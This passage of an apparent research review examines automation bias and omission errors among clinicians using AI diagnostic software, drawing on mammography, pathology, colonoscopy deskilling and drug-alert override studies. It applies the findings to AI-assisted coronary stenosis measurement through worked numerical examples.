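Wrong advice in these experiments often made readers more likely to find disease. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a wrong suggestion that put a mammogram in a higher category. On the brain scans, inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 false marks, compared with nine when they read the same places without the program. They recommended catheter angiography, which is invasive, only once in either condition, so they apparently responded to their doubts with a harmless test. An operator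 can likewise measure flow before placing a stent, unless the false reading is high enough to make the flow test seem unnecessary.

The program also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the true aneurysms without it and all of them with it. They found more because they were willing to follow its marks, but this also led them to make errors when the marks were wrong.

A newer mammography experiment suggests that readers may be fairly good at dismissing false marks. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a test set of 60 mammograms in which the AI missed findings in 14 cases and made false marks in 14. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* appears to cover the same study. It quotes the investigators, who advise vendors to concentrate on reducing missed findings because "human readers may dismiss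 false-positive suggestions".

### A percentage, a cutoff and a countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. None of the experiments described above asked for a numerical estimate. The participants first worked alone, then estimated the same images again at least two weeks later with an AI prediction on the screen. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

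The predictions came from a working AI model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an error that puts the estimate on the wrong side of 25% matters more than an equally large error elsewhere on the scale.

On average, the AI made the estimates more accurate. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. However, the AI did slightly more harm than good at the 25% cutoff. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants moved to the AI's side of the cutoff after being on the other side when working alone. They were right to move in 29 cases and wrong in 38.

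Rosbach and colleagues treat those 38 cases, 7% of all assisted estimates, as the rate of automation bias. Some of them probably had nothing to do with the AI, because people rarely give the same estimate twice. The experiment had no second unassisted round to measure how many estimates would have become wrong anyway.

The 7% also can't be compared directly with the 31% of wrong suggestions that cardiology fellows accepted in Brno, because the Brno figure counts only cases in which the suggestion was wrong. If software is wrong in 20 of 100 readings and operators accept 6 of those, the rate is 6% of all readings but 30% of the wrong ones.

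On average, participants' final estimates lay about halfway between their own earlier estimate and the AI's prediction, and most participants neither ignored the AI nor copied it. In advice experiments generally, people move only about 30% of the way. Moving halfway can be sensible when the advice is independent and well intentioned, but the participants also moved towards poor predictions, although not as far.

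The same behaviour could change treatment in the catheterization laboratory. Suppose an operator correctly judges a narrowing to be 62%, which calls for a flow test, and the software wrongly reports 80%. If the operator moves 30% of the way towards the software's figure, the new estimate is 67% and the plan is still a flow test. If the operator moves halfway, the estimate is 71%, which is enough to justify a stent without a flow test under the American guideline. Acting on that estimate would be a commission error, even though the operator had rejected the software's figure of 80%.

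Time pressure from a countdown modestly increased reliance on the AI, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer. Estimates moved to the wrong side of the cutoff 19 times both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4), but Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically because there were so few cases.

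More experienced participants relied on the AI less, with reliance falling by about 0.06 at each step up the four experience bands, which ran from under five years to over 15. This is a much smaller difference than in the radiology experiments. Participants also relied on the AI more when they felt confident about the assisted answer, so an operator's confidence after seeing the software's reading is poor evidence that they checked it.

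### Wrong advice from language models and from people

Planning systems such as CA-GPT, described in the previous section, give advice in sentences instead of marks or measurements. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of written advice with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For one group, the investigators had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the physicians who received unmodified suggestions.

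Sánchez reports the direction of this effect but not its size. Every physician in the trial took the course, so the trial shows that physicians can be misled after such training, but not whether the training helped. A recommendation in fluent language may be harder to check than a mark on an image, because the physician has to redo much of the reasoning to find the mistake.

In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice but were told that it came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. This comparison comes close to separating automation bias from a general tendency to follow advice, and it suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias is this general tendency.

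If the same is true in the catheterization laboratory, a wrong figure from the software misleads clinicians about as much as one from a senior colleague. The software could still do more harm overall, because it gives a figure for every patient and can repeat the same mistake in similar arteries.

Older research found smaller effects than the mammography experiment. Rosbach and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice from decision software raises the risk of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians working alone would get 20 of 100 decisions wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25. Rosbach and colleagues credit the estimate to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, but it appears to originate in a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues.

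Rosbach and colleagues also cite a range of 6% to 11% from Goddard's review for how often clinicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. The studies behind these estimates covered tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and prescribing drugs, mostly with yes-or-no decisions and few images. The estimates are useful mainly as history because both the software and the tasks have changed.

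### Experts who ignored the software

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined why studies of AI systems that explain their advice have produced contradictory results. Many of the studies they cite found automation bias, but others found little or none. Even among studies of experts using systems that suggest a single answer, one found the bias and another did not.

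Experts can form their own opinion and recognize an implausible answer, which may help some of them resist wrong advice. But expertise alone is not enough. The very experienced radiologists who followed wrong BI-RADS categories were working in their own specialty, and so were the pathologists who followed wrong advice.

Cardiologists can also go wrong by trusting software too little. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, tested five American cardiologists on 200 heart ultrasounds. Half of the patients had severe narrowing of the aortic valve, and the AI identified all 100. The cardiologists found 79.4% of these severe cases on their own. With the AI they found 83.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and still missed about one in six.

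No cardiologist in the study accepted the AI's advice consistently. Most errors occurred in patients whose valve was severely narrowed but whose pressure readings looked mild. The cardiologists seem to have trusted the familiar measurement over the AI. Playford and colleagues, who helped develop the AI, blame entrenched reporting habits. They also note that less experienced cardiologists seemed more willing to follow the AI, but the study had only five readers and so provides little evidence for this difference.

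The AI was right about every severe case, so following it more often would have helped. The results therefore don't show that cardiologists would resist wrong advice. They show that cardiologists can keep to their own reading when the software contradicts it. In a coronary procedure, doing so would protect patients from some wrong readings but deprive others of correct ones.

Cardiologists expect to keep their own judgment when AI disagrees with them. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Frings, 2026) reports a survey of 61 British consultant cardiologists. On average, they said they would need to be 65% to 69% sure of their own diagnosis to disregard an AI that disagreed, and they would typically order another test, review the data or ask a colleague. The survey used hypothetical cases, and cardiologists may act differently during a real procedure.

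### How far the results apply to a coronary procedure

The size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Acceptance rates from these experiments therefore cannot be applied directly to PCI, but it is possible to say how some of the differences between the experiments and PCI would probably change them.

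Operators would probably accept a larger share of errors if errors were rarer. The experimenters made 30% to 50% of their suggestions or cases wrong. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* reports a similar rate for electrocardiograms, with about 39% of automatic readings incorrect in a sample of 526 patients. Coronary software makes large errors less often, at least on suitable images, so operators have less reason to be on guard.

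If the software made fewer errors, fewer patients could be affected in total even if operators accepted a larger share of those errors. If 50 of 1,000 readings are wrong and operators accept 60% of the wrong ones, 30 patients are affected. If 300 are wrong and operators accept 40% of those, 120 are affected.

A wrong measurement in millimetres would also be harder to notice than a wrong diagnosis, which can be plainly absurd. Both wrong diameters in the earlier sizing example looked believable. Cardiologists' own estimates of percentage narrowing vary so much that a software error of 10 points may pass for ordinary disagreement. Avram and colleagues point out that their model tends to overestimate narrowings because it learned from human visual estimates. An operator who checks such a model's readings by eye is likely to confirm the overestimate.

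Judging by the pathology experiment, time pressure during a live procedure would probably increase reliance on the software. But a ten-second countdown is a crude imitation of an emergency procedure, and some evidence suggests the effect isn't simple. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* analyzed 159,630 routine electrocardiograms and found that physicians changed about 30% of the automatic reports and were more likely to do so outside regular hours. The patients or their tracings may have been more complicated at those times, but physicians evidently don't always accept more reports when conditions are difficult.

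Repeated use could make clinicians rely on the software more or less, and experiments that last one or two sessions can't measure this. Most of the 23 British clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024) did not trust electrocardiogram software, which they had seen make obvious mistakes. One recalled that the first thing trainees learn is to ignore the automatic reading.

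Coronary operators may get less of this feedback, since a falsely low AI-QCA reading can lead them to skip the test that would reveal the error. After hundreds of readings that seemed correct, an operator might reasonably trust the software, even though many of those readings were never checked.

Participants may also take less care when a mistake can't harm a real patient. But Kim, Schramm and colleagues think that their radiologists probably read the scans more thoroughly than usual, because they had been told to look for aneurysms and had no other work to do. An operator, by contrast, has to divide attention between the software and the patient.

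Coronary operators are specialists, which is one of several reasons they should be less likely to accept a wrong reading. In most of the experiments, specialists resisted wrong advice better than beginners did. But this benefit may not extend to every tool, because a cardiologist can have 20 years' experience with angiograms and very little with OCT, like a third of the participants in the Ultreon reader study.

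Operators also usually see the angiogram before the software finishes measuring it, so they can form their own impression. The radiologists in the brain study had to look at the AI's marks first, which probably made them easier to influence. Operators using OCT have less chance to form their own impression if the coloured calcium marks appear with the image.

Being able to check the software's reading by another method is probably the strongest protection against a wrong answer. None of the experiments gave participants anything like a pressure wire. But operators use a pressure wire only if they doubt the reading or follow a rule that requires a second test. Checking also protects less against errors in stent size than against errors in the decision to treat. An operator can measure flow before placing a stent, but if the software has overstated the artery's diameter and no one measures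 it again, the first sign of the error may be damage to the artery after the stent expands.

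## What clinicians miss when the software stays silent

If the software overlooks a narrowing or an arc of calcium, the screen looks the same as it would for a healthy artery. A wrong reading gives the operator something to check, but to find what the software missed, the operator has to search the whole image as carefully as if there were no software. An operator who doesn't may miss it too, which is called an omission error.

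No study appears to have measured omission errors during coronary procedures. The best evidence comes from X-rays and scans of other organs.

### How a missing mark changes the search

Clinicians may search less when a program is searching too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when a program was looking for polyps. The eye-tracking study of Ultreon hinted at something similar in OCT.

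Marks on one part of an image also draw attention away from the rest. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which marks on mammograms attracted people's attention even when the investigators told them to ignore the marks. On an angiogram, a box around a narrowing in the middle of an artery could distract the operator from an unmarked narrowing further down.

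People may also treat the absence of a mark as a negative test result. Patterson and Kunar examined this with 152 volunteers from a university research panel, none with medical expertise. Each volunteer looked for cancer in 300 mammogram images. Thirty of the images contained cancer, and the software flagged 20 of them. Some volunteers saw a message only when the software suspected cancer. Others saw a message on every image, so a cancer the software had not flagged was labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

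The gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was larger when the software displayed a message on every image. Volunteers missed the fewest cancers overall when it displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. This suggests that a coronary program that labels every segment as normal or abnormal might discourage clinicians from searching more than one that only marks narrowings. The experiments had no group without software, so they can't show whether the volunteers would have found more of the unflagged cancers on their own. In one of the four experiments, volunteers missed more flagged cancers than unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain.

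### Missed cancers on mammograms and chest X-rays

Radiologists were using detection software on mammograms long before today's AI. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues compared readers who had such a program with a separate group who did not. Of the cancers the program had failed to mark, readers with the program detected 21% and readers without it detected 46%. Because the groups were made up of different people, a difference in skill could explain part of the gap. In 2013, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues reported that a mammography program slightly helped weaker readers find easier cancers but made the best readers worse at finding difficult ones.

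Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, avoided comparing different groups by testing the same radiologists with and without AI results. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They did this four times, at least a month apart. The first session had no AI results. In the other three, each X-ray came with a supposed AI result of "normal" or "abnormal" that the investigators had chosen. The investigators labelled four of the cancers normal and eight healthy X-rays abnormal. They excluded one radiologist from the analysis who saw through the cover story.

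| Session | Share of the four mislabelled cancers missed |
|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% |
| AI result, which radiologists believed would stay in the patient's file | 33.0% |
| AI result, which they believed would be deleted | 26.7% |
| AI result kept, with a box around the suspicious area on "abnormal" X-rays | 20.7% |

The increase was large, but it is based on only 20 readings per session, from five radiologists each reading four cancers. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, and the plausible range for the 33.0% is 21.5% to 46.9%. Practice is unlikely to explain the increase, because the session without AI came first and practice should have reduced later misses.

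The boxes appeared only on X-rays labelled abnormal, so they could not have marked the four cancers mislabelled as normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the other X-rays. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain why misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7%.

Two other chest X-ray studies had different outcomes when the software missed a finding. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* (2021) describes a physician who withdrew a correct finding after the software failed to mark it. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* (2022), readers found 12 of the 13 lesions that the software missed. A lesion counted as found if at least one reader detected it, so most of the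 readers could have missed it.

### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have used more capable software and usually report that it helps on average. Some also contain clues about what happens when the software misses something.

In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues, 2026), two experienced endoscopists read 249 videos from a swallowed camera. One used AI and the other did not, and they swapped roles halfway through. They found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions with AI and 86.4% without it.

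The endoscopists were supposed to watch the entire video, but when they used AI they recorded no lesions that the software hadn't flagged. They missed 18 lesions, either when the software didn't flag them or when they dismissed a correct flag, and the other endoscopist found all 18 without AI. The average still improved greatly because the software flagged almost everything. It drew about 1,470 boxes per video, 63% of which did not match a confirmed lesion. The total excluded lesions that neither endoscopist found, so the true share of misses was probably higher both with and without AI.

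In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), readers' overall score rose from 68.9% to 90.0% with AI, where guessing would score 50%. But when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they followed it in 70% of cases.

Neither the ultrasound study nor the chest X-ray experiment shows that an AI's misses mislead clinicians more than its false alarms do. The ultrasound readers followed 76% of the AI's false alarms, a slightly higher share than of its misses. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong "abnormal" labels raised the false alarm rate from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%, at least as large an increase as in missed cancers. In both studies, though, the AI gave an explicit negative result instead of showing nothing. Silence may be harder to resist, mainly because nothing prompts clinicians to check, but experiments have not clearly confirmed this.

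*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) provides contrary evidence. A second reader reviewed a first opinion from either AI or a person. When that opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given it. But the AI's weakness was raising too many false alarms, so many of the errors that readers corrected were probably false alarms, which are visible, rather than missed cancers.

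When clinicians miss a finding that the software did not flag, they may have relied too much on the software, or the finding may be hard for anyone to see. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) asked readers to re-examine 15 cancers that AI had missed and 11 that people had missed. The readers saw no lesion in 29% of their assessments of the cancers that AI had missed and in 16% of their assessments of those that people had missed. To measure over-reliance, investigators therefore have to compare aided and unaided reading of the same missed findings, as Bernstein and colleagues did.

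### When software improves detection overall

A short formula shows how good software can improve average detection while making clinicians worse at finding what it misses:

aided sensitivity = s × a + (1 − s) × m

Here s is the share of real narrowings that the software flags, a is the share of those flagged narrowings that the operator accepts, and m is the share of unflagged narrowings that the operator still finds.

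In its main validation, AI-QCA found 89.2% of narrowings. Suppose that operators accept 97% of the correct flags and would find 90% of all narrowings without the software. Out of 1,000 narrowings, the software flags 892, and operators accept about 865 of those. The total found then depends on how many of the 108 unflagged narrowings the operators find.

| Share of unflagged narrowings found (m) | Total found with software | Compared with 900 found without it |
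|---|---|---|
| 90% | 962 | 62 more |
| 50% | 919 | 19 more |
| 32% | 900 | no difference |
| 20% | 887 | 13 fewer |
| 0% | 865 | 35 fewer |

Operators therefore benefit from the software as long as they find more than about 32% of what it misses. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists found between 67% and 79% of the cancers labelled normal, well above that threshold, but the mammogram readers in 2004 found only 21% of the unmarked cancers. These rates come from other tasks and don't predict how coronary operators would do.

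The result also depends heavily on the assumption that operators accept 97% of correct flags. If they accepted only 90%, they would need to find 90% of the unflagged narrowings to match their unaided performance. The formula also leaves out false alarms, so higher sensitivity doesn't always mean better decisions.

### What coronary CT studies leave out

No coronary CT study appears to report readers' sensitivity separately for narrowings that the software missed. *Artificial intelligence stenosis diagnosis in coronary CTA* comes close and shows why that figure matters. Two radiologists with little cardiac experience used AI to read CT scans from 196 patients, and two others with similar experience read the same scans without it. Invasive angiography had shown a narrowing of at least 50% in 228 vessels.

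The AI identified 178 of those 228 vessels (78.1%) and rated the other 50 below the cutoff. The radiologists with AI found 67.1% and 69.3% of the 228, compared with 53.2% and 61.2% for those without it. The first aided radiologist's 67.1% is 153 vessels, which could be 153 that the AI also identified and none that it missed, or 103 that it identified and all 50 that it missed. The published totals fit both, so m could be anything from 0 to 1.

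The totals show some under-reliance, since the AI had correctly identified 178 vessels and this radiologist must have rejected at least 25 of those findings. The benefit of AI is also uncertain, because different people read with and without it, and the four readers did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

### Losses in distal and diffuse disease

Software that improves readings on average can still make them worse in the part of the artery where it performs worst. In the validation of AI-QCA described earlier, misses were more frequent in the far ends of the arteries. Harrabi and colleagues found a similar pattern with their angiogram model. Of the 1,493 patients it classified as having no obstructive narrowing, 89 (6%) had one. Just over half of those misses were in distal segments or branches.

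AI that detects blood clots in the lungs has the same weakness. According to *Evaluation of artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection on CTPA* (2026), the software missed more clots in small distal vessels than in large ones, even though reading with AI was more accurate overall.

This example uses invented rates that give the same totals as before. It splits 1,000 narrowings into two groups, those in the main stretches of the arteries and those in the distal segments and branches. In both groups, operators accept 97% of the correct flags and find 40% of the unflagged narrowings.

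| Location | Narrowings | Flagged by software | Found without software | Found with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main stretches | 800 | 760 | 736 | 753 |
| Distal segments and branches | 200 | 132 | 164 | 155 |
| All | 1,000 | 892 | 900 | 908 |

With the software, operators found eight more narrowings overall but nine fewer in the distal segments and branches. A study that reported only the totals would show that the software helped, but not that operators found fewer distal narrowings. The harm might be modest, since operators leave many distal narrowings untreated because the vessels are small. But an operator who misses a narrowing just beyond a planned stent could choose a stent that is too short.

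Harrabi and colleagues report that over 98% of the model's negative results were correct in every group of segments, and conclude that a normal result reliably excludes obstructive disease. That percentage is high partly because most segments are healthy. If 30 of 1,000 distal segments were narrowed and a program missed half of them, 98.5% of its negative results would still be correct. An operator who sees only this figure may think it is safe to stop searching.

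AI-QCA can also understate diffuse disease, and a low number may reassure the operator. Patients with complex disease may also have more narrowings for the software to miss. In *Segment-wise Evaluation in X-ray Angiography Stenosis Detection*, Popp, Abd El Al and colleagues (2024) tested an older detector in Berlin and found a patient-level sensitivity of only 59% for narrowings above 75% in such patients. Newer models are considerably better, but validations that exclude complex disease give little indication of how often these models miss it.

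### Whether clinicians lose skill

Operators can catch the software's misses only if they can still read an image well without it. The main evidence that regular use of AI weakens this ability comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI to find polyps in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists, with an average of 27.6 years' experience, worked in both periods.

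Before they began using AI, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI (22.4%). The difference remained after the investigators adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. Other explanations are possible because the investigators did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani notes that colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Busier endoscopists may have had less time for each patient. Osmani also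 doubts that people with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

The mix of patients may also have changed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They also acknowledge that detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

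With AI switched on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Endoscopists could have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, but a heavier workload or a change in patients could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. It found no lasting loss in how often they detected a polyp of at least 5 mm.

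| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists improved while they had the AI. After they stopped using it, their results were about the same as before they had it, once the investigators adjusted for differences between individual endoscopists. The experienced group's results did not change significantly at any stage. Because the AI did not measurably help them, they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The trial could also have missed a modest loss.

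The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. Coronary operators are more likely to resemble the Polish endoscopists, because they would use AI-QCA on most patients and work without it when it fails, for example when arteries cross on the image.

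Other colonoscopy research is more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that study a reassuring signal. But endoscopists could have improved through ordinary practice over those three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists. Sánchez found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

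Loss of skill from using AI is a concern in cardiology, but so far it has not been shown. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026), a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, warns that heart ultrasound staff could lose skills and stop questioning wrong results. No study appears to have measured how well coronary operators read angiograms or OCT unaided before and after they began to use AI.

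Colonoscopy is also an imperfect guide to what would happen to coronary operators. Endoscopists search for polyps, while coronary operators both search for narrowings and estimate their severity. Visual estimates of severity are often too high, so an operator who stopped relying on them might lose little. Regular comparison with measured values could even make an operator's estimates more accurate. Losing the habit of searching the distal vessels or questioning a reference diameter would matter more, because the operator needs those habits when the software is wrong.

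Laboratories could test for this loss of skill by having operators read a set of stored angiograms without software before AI-QCA is adopted, then comparable sets at intervals afterward. Operators at hospitals without AI-QCA would do the same for comparison. The sets would need to include distal and diffuse disease, since a test of only easy narrowings could miss the most important loss of skill.

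## Measuring reliance: what override rates do and do not show

To learn whether its operators rely too much or too little on AI readings, a laboratory might start by counting how often they override the readings. Coronary researchers have rarely published such counts. Most research on overrides concerns software that warns physicians about prescriptions, where a high override rate can mean that physicians ignore good advice or that the advice is poor.

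### Overrides of drug alerts

When a physician orders two drugs that may interact, the hospital's ordering system can show a warning. If the physician dismisses the warning instead of changing the order, that counts as an override. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8% for these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

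Clinicians can override 80% of alerts without relying on them too little, because many alerts aren't worth following. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides and the reasons physicians gave for them. Pharmacists, physicians or nurses had checked many of the overrides against guidelines and patients' records, and they judged between 29.4% and 100% of those appropriate, depending on the study.

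Two intensive care studies in that review had similar override rates for drug interaction alerts, about 87% and 92%. Reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 82% appropriate in the second. Some of this difference may be because the reviewers did not all use the same criteria.

A single badly designed rule can also dominate the override rate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a teaching hospital, almost half of them for one combination of blood thinners. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of the alerts, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases.

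The override rate also depends on how hard an alert is to ignore. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders 1.0%. The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so alert design explains only part of the difference. Some alerts also appear at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted physicians to verify a patient's home medications before the pharmacist had finished the previous step.

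An override isn't always a rejection, either. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure, most often because they wanted to repeat the measurement. Similarly, a coronary operator who sets aside the software's reading of 75% stenosis and passes a pressure wire is seeking another measurement.

Hospitals worry about high override rates mainly because of alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many irrelevant warnings that they start dismissing useful ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit. But researchers seldom measure fatigue directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined a measure of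 fatigue, the number of alerts, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline.

### Why measurements are harder to count

An alert in an ordering system interrupts the physician, who usually has to respond, and the system records the response. An AI-QCA reading requires no response. If the reading is 62% and the operator thinks the narrowing is 80%, the operator can ignore the reading and place a stent. The software's log would then show an unedited measurement, just as if the operator had agreed with it. An operator can also adjust the outline slightly, which the log records as an edit, and then follow the result. Low editing rates, such as the one Kwon and colleagues described among Korean cardiologists, are therefore only a rough guide to acceptance.

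The meaning of an override rate also depends on how accurate the software usually is. A drug alert appears only when the system suspects a problem, and it is often a false alarm. AI-QCA measures every artery the operator submits and is usually about right. An 80% override rate would suggest serious trouble with AI-QCA, while a 5% rate could be ideal or dangerous, depending on which readings the operators overrode. Clinicians probably learn to dismiss alerts after seeing irrelevant ones, and to accept AI-QCA's measurements after a long run of good ones.

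### How often cardiologists changed estimates of heart function

The closest cardiac evidence comes from ultrasound measurements of ejection fraction, the percentage of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves it with each beat. A sonographer, the technician who performs the scan, often traces the chamber to calculate this percentage, and a cardiologist then confirms or adjusts the tracing.

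In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (2023), He, Kwan and colleagues randomly assigned 3,495 stored ultrasound examinations from one Los Angeles hospital to receive a first estimate from either AI or a sonographer. Ten cardiologists then made the final estimates without knowing whether AI or a sonographer had made the first.

| Result | AI estimated first | Sonographer estimated first |
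|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist made any change | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Cardiologist changed the estimate by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Change crossed the 35% line for considering an implanted defibrillator | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Final estimate was more than 5 points from an earlier cardiologist's reading | 50.1% | 54.5% |

The override rate for the AI was thus 63%, 17% or 1%, depending on what counts as an override. A coronary laboratory also has to decide what to count. Correcting a stenosis reading from 62% to 64% would rarely affect the patient, but correcting one from 68% to 72% might lead to a stent.

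Greater accuracy is a likelier explanation than deference for why cardiologists changed the AI's estimates less often. A preference for machines can hardly explain the gap between the groups, since the cardiologists mostly couldn't tell which estimates came from AI. They guessed correctly for 32% of examinations, guessed wrongly for 24% and were unsure about the rest. Their final estimates in the AI group were also slightly closer to the earlier cardiologist's reading, which they had not seen. Other AI has also performed well at this kind of task. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* describes a validation in which automated measurements differed less from each human reader than three readers differed from one another.

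But the cardiologists do seem to have deferred to whichever estimate they saw first. They changed it by more than five points in 17% or 27% of examinations, depending on its source, yet their final estimate differed by that much from the earlier cardiologist's in about half. If they had measured independently, they would probably have departed from the first estimate much more often. He et al. attribute this deference to anchoring, but the earlier cardiologist may also have measured different heartbeats, which could explain part of the difference.

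### Two operators with the same override rate

Suppose the software measures 100 narrowings and gets 15 of them wrong. Operators A and B each override 20 readings. Operator A corrects 12 wrong readings and rejects 8 good ones, while operator B corrects 3 wrong readings and rejects 17 good ones.

| Software's reading | A accepts | A overrides | B accepts | B overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (15) | 3 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
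| Right (85) | 77 | 8 | 68 | 17 |
| Total (100) | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

Two error rates separate the operators:

over-reliance = wrong readings accepted ÷ all wrong readings

under-reliance = right readings rejected ÷ all right readings

Operator A accepts 3 of the 15 wrong readings (20%) and rejects 8 of the 85 right ones (9%). Operator B accepts 12 of the 15 wrong readings (80%) and rejects 17 of the 85 right ones (20%). If overriding a wrong reading always fixes it and overriding a right one always causes an error, A makes 11 errors and B makes 29. Accepting every reading would have produced 15 errors, so A does better than the software alone and B does worse.

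B overrides 20% of the wrong readings and 20% of the right ones. Choosing 20 readings to override at random would give the same result on average. An operator like B does not filter out the software's mistakes, although they may look independent because they often disagree with it.

Alert studies usually review only the overrides. Reviewers would find 60% of A's overrides justified and 15% of B's, so this method would flag B, but it would miss some other over-reliant operators. If operator C overrode only two readings, both of them wrong, reviewers would find all of C's overrides justified, even though C had accepted 13 of the 15 wrong readings.

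### What the operator thought first

Accepting a wrong reading doesn't prove that the software misled the operator. Suppose B accepted 12 wrong readings but had already made the same mistake by eye in 8 of them. In that case, the software changed B's mind from right to wrong only 4 times.

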